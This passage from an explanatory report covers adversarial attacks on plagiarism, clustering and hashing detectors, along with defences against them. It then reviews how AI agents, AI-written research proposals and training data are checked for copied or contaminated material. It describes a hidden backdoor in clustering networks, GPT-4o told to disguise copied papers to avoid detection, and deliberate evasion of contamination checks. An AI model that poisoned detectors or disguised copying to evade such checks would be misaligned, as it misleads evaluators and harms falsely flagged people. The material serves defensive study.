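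Biggio and colleagues also tested hiding by altering 100 images of a 3 so that they would join the group of 6s. With moderate changes, the 3s joined the 6s, the other groups stayed as they were, and the altered images still looked like 3s. Larger changes worked less well. Some altered images had been linking the rest to the 6s, and when they moved closer to the 6s, the algorithm could separate the two groups again. The researchers suggest that attackers might need to alter only a few of the items they want to hide, but they didn't test this.

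In all these experiments, the attacker could create an item directly from the desired feature values. Writing a readable essay whose shingles place it at a chosen point between two other essays would be much harder.

### Bridges between copied apps

In DBSCAN, a widely used grouping algorithm, only core items can extend a group. A core item has at least a set number of items, called MinPts, within the joining distance, counting itself. A core item therefore needs more than one link when MinPts is above 2, but when MinPts is 2, any linked item is a core item and DBSCAN gives the same groups as single linkage.

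In *AnDarwin*, Crussell, Gibler and Chen describe a detector of copied Android apps that they ran on 265,359 apps from 17 markets. It groups similar apps with DBSCAN and treats a group with more than one developer as a sign of plagiarism. Crussell and Kegelmeyer later attacked the detector, using 273 of its groups, which contained 1,394 apps. When bridging apps join the groups of two honest developers, both developers look like plagiarists. Crussell and Kegelmeyer found that even a few merges greatly reduced the detector's accuracy. Bridging items are easier to make for apps than for essays because an app can contain code that never runs.

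The operator can make bridging harder by raising the similarity threshold or MinPts. The table shows how many items an attacker needs to bridge two groups with nothing in common, calculated from a formula by Crussell and Kegelmeyer. The counts exclude up to twice MinPts extra items that the attacker may need to make the ends of the bridge dense enough.

| Similarity threshold | MinPts of 2 or 3 | MinPts of 5 | MinPts of 11 |
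|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 17 | 44 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 37 | 94 |

Someone who can upload apps freely could still manage 44. With MinPts at 5, an original and three copies would never form a group because they are only four items. Crussell and Kegelmeyer also warn that stricter settings miss real plagiarism.

They had more success cleaning the data. They trained a classifier to recognise bridging items by how unusual they are compared with the rest of the collection, then removed the suspected items and grouped the remaining apps. Training on as few as five simulated merges restored accuracy almost completely. Recovery was less reliable when the attacker started with the largest groups and merged many of them. In each test, the attacker chose groups the same way as the simulated attacker in the training data, so the results don't show how well the classifier would handle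 an unfamiliar strategy.

### Altering one item to move others

Algorithms based on averages avoid simple bridging, but an attacker can still make someone else's item switch groups by changing their own. K-means divides items into a set number of groups so that the squared distances from each item to its group's average add up to as little as possible. Suppose it has to divide two items at 0, two at 5 and eight at 9 into two groups. Putting the 5s with the 0s gives a total of 25, while putting them with the 9s gives 25.6, so they go with the 0s. An attacker who owns one of the 5s then changes it to 9. Keeping the other 5 with the 0s now gives a total of 16.7, while putting it with the 9s gives 14.4, so it moves to the group with the 9s even though its own value hasn't changed.

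Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2019), in *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*, call this spill-over. They proved that it can happen with k-means and tested it by altering one item near the boundary between two groups and counting all the items that changed groups, including the altered one. K-means was hardly affected, with two wheat seeds changing groups in one dataset and five hand postures in another. They also tested Ward's method, which repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the spread around their averages. With this method, between two and 24 handwritten digits changed groups, out of 164 to 192 in the affected group.

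The attack is harder to clean up than bridging because the altered item isn't an outlier. By the researchers' measure, at least a tenth of the items in each dataset were more unusual than it was, so the classifier that Crussell and Kegelmeyer trained to spot unusual items might miss it.

### Attacks that treat the algorithm as a black box

In *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering*, Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo (2020) assume an attacker who can see the data and the resulting groups but doesn't know which algorithm the defender uses. The attacker makes small random changes to some items, then keeps and combines the changes that disturb the grouping most, using 110 trials in total. The attack damaged the groupings that k-means and other methods produced for clothing pictures, photographs and newsgroup posts. It still worked when the defender ran several versions of an algorithm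 and kept the best grouping, which usually helps against random errors.

The attack also beat spill-over when limited to altering a single item. Cinà and colleagues moved 12 items on images of 2s and 3s, compared with two for Chhabra and colleagues, and their maximum change to any pixel was half as large. The attack worked on a second sample of clothing pictures too, although the attacker had seen only the first.

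These results overstate the threat from one plagiarist in two ways. The strongest attacks on the clothing pictures altered up to 60% of one group, far more than most submitters control. For the newsgroup posts, the researchers changed the numbers representing each post without having to write a readable post that would produce them.

Such attacks were hard to run on large collections mainly because every trial meant grouping all the items again. *Sonic* (2026), by Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues, avoids most of that work by updating only the part of the grouping that the altered items affect. It targets HDBSCAN*, a relative of DBSCAN that adapts its joining distance to different parts of the data. When the attacker controlled 1% of the items, the attack did similar damage to the older approach but ran about 27 times faster on handwritten digits and 84 times faster on a larger set of photographs.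 In one illustration, altering two items is enough to merge two of three groups, much as Biggio and colleagues had predicted. Villani and colleagues present the method as a way to test grouping algorithms on realistic amounts of data, but it also reduces the computation needed to attack large collections.

Attackers can also tamper with the images a neural network learns to group. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) describes an attack that alters some of these training images so that the network groups later images less accurately if they carry a hidden mark. Accuracy on marked images was 15.1 percentage points lower than on clean ones when the altered training images came from several categories, and 8.8 points lower when they came from only one. The network still grouped clean images well, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal the attack.

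### Copying by too many people

Some detectors ignore passages that appear in many submissions, on the reasonable assumption that everyone got them from the textbook or the teacher. According to the documentation in an older copy of Moss's submission script, Moss by default never reports a passage found in more than 10 programs, though the teacher can change this limit. The reason, according to the documentation for plagcheck, a tool that works with Moss, is that plagiarised code typically appears in two programs and few others.

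A large enough group can copy without disguising anything, because Moss ignores passages that appear in too many programs. If a student posts their solution in a class chat and ten others also hand it in, each passage appears in 11 programs and Moss reports none of these passages.

Many teachers may use a lower limit. Moss's documentation and the University of Waterloo's *Basics of Running Moss* suggest 3 or 4 for short first assignments, where honest solutions look alike. An example command in *Plagiarism Detection*, a guide for course staff at the University of New South Wales, uses 4. With that limit, a group of only five students can escape detection by submitting the same solution. The AltaVista researchers' rule of discarding shingles found in more than 1,000 documents has the same weakness, but few copied texts appear in that many documents.

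Copying on this scale happens. Maertens and colleagues added clusters to Dolos partly to show cases where a solution spreads through a large group, for instance over social media.

The teacher can give Moss the template and any other code that students may share, and Moss will ignore it wherever it appears. This removes much of the need for a frequency limit. The teacher can also run the check twice, once with the usual limit and once with a limit too high to have any effect. Passages that appear only in the second report are common to many programs but absent from the supplied code, so someone should find out where they came from. This takes time, because the second report will also list many standard ways of writing a loop or reading a file.

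### Harder joins, and what they miss

| Reply | What it prevents | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Several links for each join | Cheap bridges | Small families of copies, and groups that one real copy connects |
| Average linkage | Thin bridges between sizeable groups | Copies altered a little each time they are passed on |
| Regrouping with items removed | Bridges that depend on one item | Computing time; bridges with a spare path |
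| Limited weight for each submitter | Bridges built from one account | Links through one prolific copier; protection against fake accounts |
| Direct comparison of pairs | Accusations that rest only on a chain | Reviewers' time |

Average linkage joins two groups only if the average distance between their members is small enough. Suppose each group in the first bridging example has ten members, all close together. The nearest added item can still join a group, but the middle item is then about 0.48 from that group on average, over the limit of 0.3. The two groups therefore stay apart whatever the joining order, but the item that joined is still hidden at the group's edge, as before. Biggio and colleagues likewise expected methods based on averages or density to resist bridging better than hiding, though they hadn't tested either kind.

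Average linkage can also fail. *Robust Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) gives an example in which every item about computing has one extremely close partner among the items about sport. Single linkage, average linkage and complete linkage, which compares groups by their two most distant members, all merge these partners first and produce badly mixed groups. The paper proposes a more robust rule for joining groups, but *When is Clustering Perturbation Robust?* (2016) shows that different algorithms are stable on differently structured data. An operator therefore has to test a rule on the collection it will be used for.

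For methods that represent each group by a centre, *Adversarially robust clustering with optimality guarantees* (2023) recommends the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the group's members. An attacker can move an average any distance with one extreme item, but must control at least half the group to do the same to the median. The median offers little protection against spill-over, which requires only a slight shift in the boundary.

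Removing submissions one at a time and regrouping the rest shows which groups depend on a single submission. With single linkage, a standard algorithm can find every such submission in one pass over the links. An attacker can get around this test by adding two submissions that each link the same groups, so that removing either one leaves the groups joined. The test will also flag a student who really did copy from two classmates.

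The average result of such a test can hide a rare but damaging removal. *Average Sensitivity of Hierarchical k-Median Clustering* (2025) measures how much a grouping changes when a random item is removed, and finds that single linkage is fairly stable on many real datasets because their groups are well separated. But if three items in a collection of 10,000 form a bridge, a random removal hits one of them only 0.03% of the time. A detector should therefore check the effect of the most damaging removal.

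Limiting each submitter's weight works best where identities are hard to fake. A class already has such a limit if each student submits one program. In an app market, a saboteur can open more accounts, so the market would have to verify developers. This would also burden honest developers.

A bridge is unlikely to mislead a reviewer who compares submissions directly. In the 900-shingle example, the two end documents have a similarity of zero, which is obvious to anyone who opens them side by side. Dolos lets teachers move from a cluster to any pair within it, and Stanford's page on Moss advises that a case of plagiarism should be convincing on its own once a person has looked at the code. Checking a group of ten this way can take up to 45 comparisons, though nine may be enough if the teacher can tell who wrote the original.

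Similarly, a pipeline that deletes duplicates automatically can compare each item with the one it plans to keep from that group, and delete the item only if the two are similar enough when compared directly. This takes one extra comparison per item and leaves more repetition in the data. For example, the first and last drafts of a paper might both survive.

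## False matches made on purpose

Some attackers evade a detector by lowering a similarity score, while others try to raise one so that the detector flags work that nobody copied. They can do this by using bridging items to merge unrelated groups, or by causing a false match between two individual items.

An attacker might create false matches to bury a real one. If reviewers can check 100 flags a week and the attacker adds 2,000 false ones, the reviewers have only about a 5% chance of reaching the real one that week. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a study of proposals to scan pictures on people's phones, warns that distributors of illegal images could overwhelm a detector this way. It also mentions protesters, who would presumably want to discredit the system.

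*Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) warns that an attacker could also frame innocent people by sending manipulated images to their devices. False matches can harm people even without an accusation. *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (2020) studies unrelated texts that language software judges to have the same meaning, and points out that a system for removing duplicates could merge an attacker's text with a victim's. If the system keeps only one, the victim's text may disappear.

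### Matching anything, or one chosen item

A collision is a match between two items that are not alike. Any collision is enough to show that a detector is unreliable. An attacker who wants to frame a particular author or get a particular picture removed has to match one chosen item, which is normally much harder. With an ideal 64-bit hash, finding any collision takes roughly 4 billion attempts, while matching a chosen item takes about 18 quintillion.

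Similarity hashes lack this protection because similar inputs have similar fingerprints. An attacker can therefore tell whether a small change has brought an item closer to its target, and keep only the changes that help. According to *Bugs in our Pockets*, anonymous people produced images matching chosen targets within 48 hours of the publication of NeuralHash's code. Access makes a large difference here too, since Madden and colleagues' black-box attacks never came close to a chosen target.

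The matching threshold also helps the attacker. A detector that compares 64-bit fingerprints and allows up to three differing bits accepts 43,745 fingerprints as a match for any one item.

### A polluted reference set

Suppose a platform keeps the hashes of banned pictures and removes anything that matches. An attacker alters a banned picture so that it has the same hash as a harmless one, such as a charity's logo, and waits for the platform to add the altered copy's hash to its list. The platform then removes the unaltered logo wherever it appears.

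Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer (2020), in *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions*, modelled this attack on three simple hashes and six based on neural networks. With full knowledge of a 256-bit hash, they produced an exact collision 94% to 100% of the time, depending on the hash. They call the changes minuscule, but for the neural-network hashes, the altered pictures averaged only 0.61 to 0.66 on a common measure of visual similarity, where 1 means identical. A person who checked each new entry might have noticed some of the altered pictures.

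Collisions made for a simple hash rarely fooled a neural network, and vice versa, so Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer recommend using one of each. Two simple hashes would be a poor combination because all three simple hashes in the study begin by shrinking the picture in a similar way, and pictures that look the same after that step get the same hash from any of them. The researchers didn't attack a combined detector directly, so their results don't show how well it would resist someone who targeted both hashes at once.

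A single mistaken entry can cause similar damage without any attacker. Meta wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of banned images, and its software then removed copies across the platform, including one that a user had posted 16 months earlier. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions.

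### Reaching a chosen SimHash in Google's FLoC

FLoC was Google's proposal for showing people relevant advertisements without revealing their individual browsing histories. It computed a SimHash of the websites each person had visited in a week and put people with similar hashes in the same group. Advertisers would see only the group. Google tested FLoC in 2021 and no longer uses it.

Turati and colleagues showed that an attacker could invent browsing histories with a chosen SimHash. Each bit of a SimHash records only whether a total is positive or negative, so very different histories can produce the same bits. The researchers used film-viewing records because they couldn't get browsing histories for privacy reasons.

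| SimHash length | Successful attempts | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 95% | 2 seconds |
| 15 bits | 64% | 5 seconds |
| 20 bits | 34% | 6 seconds |
| 25 bits | 11% | 13 seconds |

An attacker could keep trying despite the low success rate at 25 bits, since nine attempts take only about two minutes. In Google's trial, 13 to 20 bits were enough to divide users into about 33,000 groups.

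The attack threatened privacy because FLoC split a group whenever both halves would be large enough. An attacker could add fake users until the group split, then repeat this until a real person shared a group mostly with fakes. Google's server received only the hashes, so it could not distinguish fake users from real ones.

These results are good evidence against short hashes, but they don't show how hard it would be to match a chosen 64-bit hash like the ones Google used for web pages. Success fell steeply as the hashes got longer, and an essay has to be readable, while a list of films only has to look plausible. But a long document has far more words to adjust than the 32 films the researchers started with.

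### Items that match almost everything

In embedding search, some items, called hubs, are close to a great many others. Hubs occur naturally when embeddings have many dimensions, but an attacker can also make one.

Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, altered pictures so that they would come up in searches for unrelated captions. They used 100 sample captions to find a point near the middle of the embeddings of likely searches, then altered a picture to move its embedding towards that point. One such picture was the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 captions, while the unaltered picture that came up first most often did so for only 102. A spammer could use this method to spread an advertisement. A saboteur who only wants to ruin the search can alter the picture more heavily, because it doesn't need to carry a message.

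The danger to a near-duplicate detector is probably smaller than one would expect from these numbers. A hub can easily outrank pictures that are only loosely related to a caption, but a real copy should usually be closer to its source than the hub is. The top search result may also fall below the matching threshold. And one hub fills only one place on a shortlist, so pushing a true source off a list of 64 candidates would take many hubs. A detector that compares only the top few candidates, or treats the top result as a match, is more vulnerable.

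Methods for reducing natural hubs don't stop an attacker who targets a single topic. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a tool for finding planted hubs. The tool runs thousands of sample searches and counts how often each item appears in the top 20 results. It also checks whether an item appears in searches on unrelated topics, and whether it keeps appearing after small changes to the searches.

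The researchers planted ten hubs in each of two collections of about 5,000 pictures. In both, the tool ranked nine of the hubs among the ten most suspicious items and all ten in the top 20, along with ten false alarms. They also ran the tool on a million ordinary web passages, none of which scored above 10. The planted hubs in the earlier tests scored 13 to 17.

Hubs limited to one topic were harder to find. When the researchers planted ten of them alongside 15 harmless items that appeared in searches on every topic, the harmless items filled the top ten places. Searching within the right topic found all ten hubs, but an operator may not know which topic to check. The researchers haven't tested the tool against attackers who know how it works. Such attackers could try to keep a hub just below the level that attracts attention.

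### The score doesn't show who copied whom

Even when two submissions share text, the score may cast suspicion on the wrong person. Jaccard similarity is symmetric, so swapping the two documents gives the same result. Containment isn't symmetric, but it shows only that one document includes another. If a 2,000-word essay contains a 100-word blog post, the student may have copied the post, or the blogger may have copied from the essay.

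Researchers have looked for clues in the writing itself to tell which text is the original, which guessing would get right half the time. Grozea and Popescu (2010), in *Who's the Thief?*, reached an accuracy of about 75% on copies that software had altered. Chong and Specia (2012), in *Linguistic and Statistical Traits Characterising Plagiarism*, used traits such as sentence length and how predictable each word was. Their method identified the original in 95% of cases when software had rewritten the text, but in only 74% when people had.

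An error rate of 26% is far too high for a misconduct case, and the method would probably do worse on student essays. The originals were books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old texts, and paid workers wrote the reworded versions. Chong and Specia also trained their measure of predictability on other originals from the same collection, so it may partly reflect how old-fashioned the prose is.

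Both submissions may also come from a source that isn't in the detector's collection. The method in *On the Reconstruction of Text Phylogeny Trees* arranges versions of a text into a family tree and always puts one of the available documents at the root, even if the true original is missing. The paper also describes finding a measure that distinguishes ancestor from descendant as especially difficult for text.

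Researchers who study older literature usually rely on dates to identify the source. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026) defines the earlier text as the source and the later text as the one that reuses it. This works well for a writer who quotes the Bible, but not for two essays submitted on the same evening.

### When the copier registers first

An upload time shows when someone submitted an item, not when they made it. A student who takes a classmate's draft and hands it in first will look like the original author. YouTube calls people who pretend to have created something first "backdaters" and lists them among the common abusers of its copyright tools.

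The folk singer Murphy Campbell encountered this problem with Content ID, YouTube's system for matching videos against files that rights holders have registered. According to Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026), someone uploaded private videos through the music distributor Vydia and used them to claim several of Campbell's performances. YouTube told Campbell that she was sharing revenue with the music's copyright owners, although the songs were old enough for anyone to use. Vydia later released the claims and banned the user.

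Vydia's founder, Roy LaManna, thought the claimant had probably noticed that Campbell's recordings weren't in the fingerprint databases and had registered them first. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, and Vydia had a stake in the matter. If it is right, the matching software worked as intended, and a stricter threshold wouldn't have protected Campbell.

A false claimant can also add new material to the copied work. Techdirt's *YouTuber Copyright Struck After Others Layer AI Voiceovers On Video Game Music* (2026) describes a YouTuber who received a copyright strike over music in the game Silent Hill 2. The claimant's track was a clear copy of the game's music with an AI-generated voice on top.

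### Protecting people from false flags

The operator can start by controlling who adds items to the reference set. YouTube limits access to Content ID because one bad file can affect thousands of videos. In the second half of 2023, YouTube judged that 6.2% of the videos reported through its public copyright form were targets of likely false ownership claims, compared with less than 1% for each of its two restricted removal tools. But Campbell's claimant had access through an approved distributor, so the limit works only if approved companies check their own customers.

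Even honest rights holders can register material that isn't theirs. YouTube describes a news channel that registered NASA's footage of a Mars rover, which led to claims against other channels, including NASA's own. YouTube advises rights holders to exclude any parts they don't own, set minimum lengths or similar limits for a match, and have a person review uncertain matches. When YouTube removes a bad reference file, it also releases every claim based on that file.

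A second comparison can catch many artificial matches if it works differently from the first. Habler and colleagues point out that an item designed to be close in meaning to many searches may rank low in a keyword search. A second comparison doesn't help someone like Campbell, because a stolen recording does match the original.

Reviewers also need to see the matching material. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that checks how original a research paper is, asks a language model for overlapping passages of at least 30 words and their locations in both papers. It then checks that each passage appears in the full texts, since a language model can invent quotations. A reviewer can often dismiss a collision between pictures at a glance, but only if the platform has kept the reference picture as well as its hash.

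If the passages do match, drafts can help show who wrote them first. A version history held by a university or an online word processor is better evidence than dates on the student's own computer, which the student can change. Early notes and abandoned paragraphs are also useful because they are harder to fake. A missing draft proves little, since many honest people overwrite old versions.

Anyone a detector flags should be able to contest the result with a person who can overturn it. YouTube's figures show how hard it is to judge such a system from outside. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of that year's claims and won more than 65% of the disputes. The low dispute rate might mean that most claims are correct, or that many people don't know how to object or don't think it's worth the trouble.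 A successful dispute doesn't always prove that the claim was wrong, because the uploader also wins if the claimant doesn't reply within 30 days.

When someone disputes a copyright claim on YouTube, the claimant makes the first decision. A university shouldn't let the person who made an accusation decide the appeal.

A successful appeal should also lead to a check of the reference item. The Oversight Board recommended that Meta reconsider banned images with many successful appeals, set a time limit for removing mistakes, and publish error rates. Meta said in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that it was beginning to test a tool that uses appeals to find the causes of false matches.

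### Stricter rules make evasion easier

Requiring two comparisons to agree reduces false matches but misses more copies. Suppose each comparison flags 90% of copies and 1% of unrelated pairs, and their errors are independent. Requiring both to flag a pair cuts false matches to 0.01% of unrelated pairs but finds only 81% of copies. Accepting a flag from either one finds 99% of copies but also flags almost 2% of unrelated pairs.

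Deliberate manipulation makes this tradeoff more severe. When a match requires both comparisons to agree, an attacker must fool both to cause a false match but can hide a copy by evading either one.

Raising the threshold has a similar drawback, because it makes copying easier to disguise. In the earlier 100-word passage with five-word shingles, it takes seven well-spaced word replacements to bring the Jaccard similarity below 0.5, but only three to bring it below 0.8. A higher threshold also doesn't stop a saboteur who registers an exact copy of someone's work, because an exact copy scores 1, which passes any threshold.

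Where people review the flags, the operator can avoid much of this tradeoff by using a loose rule to select pairs for review and a strict rule to decide on penalties. A match in either comparison might be enough for a review, while a penalty would require readable matching passages and evidence of who wrote them first.

Reviewing flags takes time, which an attacker can exploit by flooding reviewers with false matches. Grouping the flags by reference item helps if one polluted entry or hub causes most of them, because reviewers can check that item once and dismiss its false matches together. It helps much less against an attacker who makes a separate collision for each flag.

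## Checking AI agents and AI developers for copied material

Copied material can get into the work of an AI system or its developer in several ways. A model may memorise a published solution during training and later reproduce it. A developer may carelessly reuse test questions as training data, which inflates the model's test scores. Or someone may deliberately disguise copied material. A similarity score can't distinguish these cases, so it matters which of them a given study could detect.

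### Agents that enter programming contests

An AI agent is a model that works through a task by itself, for instance by writing and running code. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) tested agents on 75 contests from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build predictive models. Competitors often publish their code there, so a model may have seen it in training. The rules barred agents from looking up solutions online.

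The researchers used Dolos, with its default fragment length of 23 tokens, to compare each agent's code with the top 50 public notebooks for the same contest. They disqualify any attempt with a similarity score above 60% and have a person review it. No medal-winning submission by the agents built on GPT-4o and o1-preview scored that high, and the researchers found no plagiarism.

This is good evidence against wholesale copying but not against partial copying. An agent could take a third of its code from a notebook and stay below 60%. It could also leave Dolos with nothing to match by making an edit in every run of 23 tokens.

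Chan and colleagues also ran two tests for memorisation. They first measured how well GPT-4o's base model predicted the text of each contest's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, since models tend to predict text from their training data better. The agent did no better on contests whose text the model predicted well. They then rewrote all 75 contest descriptions to hide where they came from. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the new descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. The rewriting changed only the descriptions, so the model might still have recognised the data. Both tests cover only GPT-4o, which is now very old. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the reuse of high-level strategies is hard to detect.

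### A comparison with 1,350 published solutions

In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) checked 30 of the same contests more thoroughly, comparing the code of their agent, Malena, with 1,350 published solutions. The paper is mainly about the harness, the software that organises a model's work, and Malena uses a very simple one.

They first replaced Dolos's usual score, which they say works like Jaccard similarity, with containment, the share of the smaller file that matches the larger one. Malena's files are typically much smaller than Kaggle notebooks, so the usual score could stay low even if a whole file came from a notebook.

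Programs that use the same software libraries share some code even when nobody has copied. To see how much overlap to expect, the researchers also compared published solutions with each other. They flagged a pair only if its containment and its longest matching run both exceeded the 95th percentile for pairs of published solutions. None of the 924,750 pairs involving Malena's code met both conditions.

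| Measure | Pairs compared | Median | 90th percentile | 95th | 99th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Published with published | 0.008 | 0.077 | 0.143 | 0.453 |
| Containment | Agent with published | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.020 |
| Embeddings, averaged per file | Published with published | 0.735 | 0.877 | 0.909 | 0.968 |
| Embeddings, averaged per file | Agent with published | 0.773 | 0.880 | 0.896 | 0.919 |
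| Embeddings, best match for each chunk | Published with published | 0.634 | 0.741 | 0.778 | 0.882 |
| Embeddings, best match for each chunk | Agent with published | 0.638 | 0.713 | 0.726 | 0.746 |

The containment percentiles are less informative than they look. Judging from the number of pairs, the researchers compared 685 agent files with all 1,350 solutions. Even if every file had copied one solution, only 685 pairs, or 0.07% of the total, would show it, and the 99th percentile would barely change. In addition, about 93% of the pairs compare code for different contests. The absence of flags is much stronger evidence because the researchers applied the flagging rule to every pair.

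The rule may be somewhat lenient because Kaggle users seem to borrow from each other, which raises the containment an agent must exceed to be flagged. One in a hundred pairs of published solutions had a containment of at least 45%. Even so, the limit was only 14.3%, low enough to catch an agent that copied a substantial part of its code word for word.

The second check used embeddings, which can detect similar code even when the tokens differ. The researchers cut each file into overlapping chunks, computed an embedding for each, and compared only files for the same contest. In the middle of the similarity range, Malena's code was about as close to the published solutions as they were to each other. At the 95th and 99th percentiles, where copies would appear, it was less close to them than they were to each other. This makes widespread disguised copying unlikely but can't exclude a few cases,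 since even 100 copied files would make up only 0.16% of the 62,207 pairs.

Brilliantov and colleagues offer a third argument, based on how the models behaved. Models did much better when they could run and correct their code than when they had to write a whole solution without doing so. A model that had memorised complete solutions should have been able to write them out immediately. However, a model could remember the idea behind a winning entry and still need several attempts to make it work.

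The agents used techniques popular on Kaggle, such as pseudo-labelling, in which a model's own predictions serve as extra training data. In one contest, Malena used pseudo-labelling when run on two different underlying models. Comparing code can't show whether either model learned it from a winner's post. Even if one did, using a well-known technique isn't plagiarism.

The low scores therefore rule out extensive word-for-word copying from these 1,350 solutions, but not copying from other sources, an occasional thorough rewrite or a remembered strategy.

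Two other studies looked for memorised solutions. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a set of 284 software engineering tasks, compared agents' correct program changes with the reference changes, which are available online. It found very little similarity, whereas recited answers should have been much closer to the reference. *MLE-STAR* (2025) used the model Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare an agent's solutions with 25 Kaggle discussions, and the model judged the solutions sufficiently novel in all 75 comparisons. Such a model could in principle notice a borrowed strategy, but it was instructed to check whether the agent had simply copied and pasted. The discussions also came from only seven contests.

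### Research proposals that repeat published methods

Reused ideas are a bigger concern in research, where a paper is supposed to contribute something original. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that 50 AI-generated research documents were plagiarised and to look for the sources. Of these, 36 were new proposals written with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 14 were examples that earlier studies had published to show what AI could do.

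The experts judged that 18 documents (36%) had copied their method from one or two papers, or taken a significant part of it from two or three, without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the source papers' authors, who confirmed 12 of these cases (24% of all the documents). One proposal followed a published method step by step but changed its terms, calling a "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". Reviewers in an earlier study had missed this copying, probably because they were scoring novelty and feasibility rather than looking for a source.

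Telling the experts to presume plagiarism made them more thorough, but it may also have made them too suspicious. In four cases, the source authors lowered a score by at least two points on the five-point scale. Source authors may themselves be biased towards seeing their work in someone else's. The experts didn't examine human proposals in the same way, so the study doesn't show whether AI-generated proposals copy more than human ones do.

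It also does not show how the copying happened. The software that produced the new proposals first searched for related papers and gave them to the model, so a copied method could have come from those papers or from the model's training. Some overlap may also be independent reinvention. Gupta and Pruthi suggest that the new terms could mean the model had learned to disguise existing work. But a model might change the terms because it was asked for a novel proposal, not to avoid detection.

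To test detectors against deliberate disguise, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 480 published papers as new proposals, with instructions to avoid detection.

| Detector | Copied proposals detected |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given the source paper | 89.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the source paper | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o, searching for the source | 68.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, searching for the source | 51.3% |
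| GPT-4o, from memory | 32.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from memory | 1.3% |
| OpenScholar, an academic search system | 0 of 36 |
| Turnitin | 0 of 36 |

The models usually recognised the copying when given both documents but often failed to find the source. Candidate retrieval was therefore the main weakness here, as it was for many systems in the PAN contests. Turnitin's result isn't surprising, because it mainly matches text and GPT-4o had reworded everything. With only 36 proposals tested, Turnitin's true detection rate could be as high as about 8%.

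All the test proposals were copies, so these figures don't measure false alarms. A detector that called every proposal plagiarised would have scored 100%. The models are also old, and current ones may be better at both searching and disguising.

### How developers remove test items from training data

AI developers measure their models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. If those questions are also in the training data, a model can score well by reproducing memorized answers. Developers therefore search their training data for test items and remove what they find, a process called decontamination. This means developers run the detector on their own data, and any match it misses may make their model look better.

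For the final stages of training its Beam model, Reflection AI turned each training sample into a set of seven-character runs. It used MinHash to find likely matches, then calculated their exact Jaccard similarity. Two samples counted as duplicates at a similarity of 0.95, or 0.80 if either came from a test. The lower threshold makes sense because wrongly removing one training sample does little harm, while leaving a test item in the training data can inflate the model's score.

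A 300-character maths question in which no seven-character run repeats has 294 such runs. Changing two digits that are far apart alters 14 of them, which lowers the similarity to 280/308, or 0.91. Two training questions that differ in this way would both stay in the data. Changing five such digits lowers the similarity to 259/329, or 0.79, so a training question that differed from a test question in only five digits could pass the check, even though anyone who had learned to solve one could solve the other.

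Reflection AI acknowledges that the method can miss paraphrases, translations and short questions inside long documents, and calls it a "practical but imperfect control". It also removed software engineering training tasks that matched a test task's identity or code change. An identity check works even if someone has rewritten the task description.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a group of open models, describes a different rule. The developers looked for eight-word or eight-token runs shared with 208 benchmarks, gave rare runs more weight, and required closer matches for short test items. They found contamination to be rare, affecting at most 0.026% of documents in any type of data. That is still 260 documents per million, and the figure leaves out any reworded questions that the rule missed.

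Some developers treat low overlap with benchmarks as evidence that their results are sound. *CHIMERA* (2026), which presents a set of AI-generated training questions, reports that the questions share no 13-word runs and almost no eight-word runs with two difficult benchmarks. It concludes that contamination is unlikely to explain the model's gains. The figures make word-for-word copying unlikely, but a reworded benchmark question could share no eight-word run with the original.

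Even a simple check works only if developers apply it to all their data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that 175 of its 450 logic test questions (38.9%) shared a 13-word or 13-token run with the training data. Both sets came from the same pool of questions. The software had checked the other sources but skipped that pool because the team assumed it was used only for testing. Removing the overlapping questions changed individual models' scores by 0.7 to 22.2 percentage points, though some of that change may be because the remaining questions were easier or harder. The overlap alone could not show whether the reuse was deliberate, but the team's account of the mistake makes clear that it was careless.

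### Test questions in other words

In 2023 Yang, Chiang and colleagues showed that reworded test questions could pass overlap checks and still raise a model's score. In 2024 Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues considered developers who evade contamination checks on purpose. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) followed up by measuring how often reworded questions occur in real training data.

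Researchers studied Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. They searched 1% of the data from its main training stage and all the data from its later stages, using embeddings to find the closest matches to each test question. A language model then judged whether each match was a semantic duplicate, an item that teaches a model how to solve the test question even if the wording is different. For example, for a test question that asks for a program to flatten a nested list, the researchers found a program in the training data that does the same job by a different method and shares almost no text with the reference answer.

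The researchers found at least one semantic duplicate for every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of the questions from CodeForces, a programming contest site. They then tested whether published decontamination methods would have removed the duplicates.

| Method | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared string of 50 characters (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
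| Shared 13-gram (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
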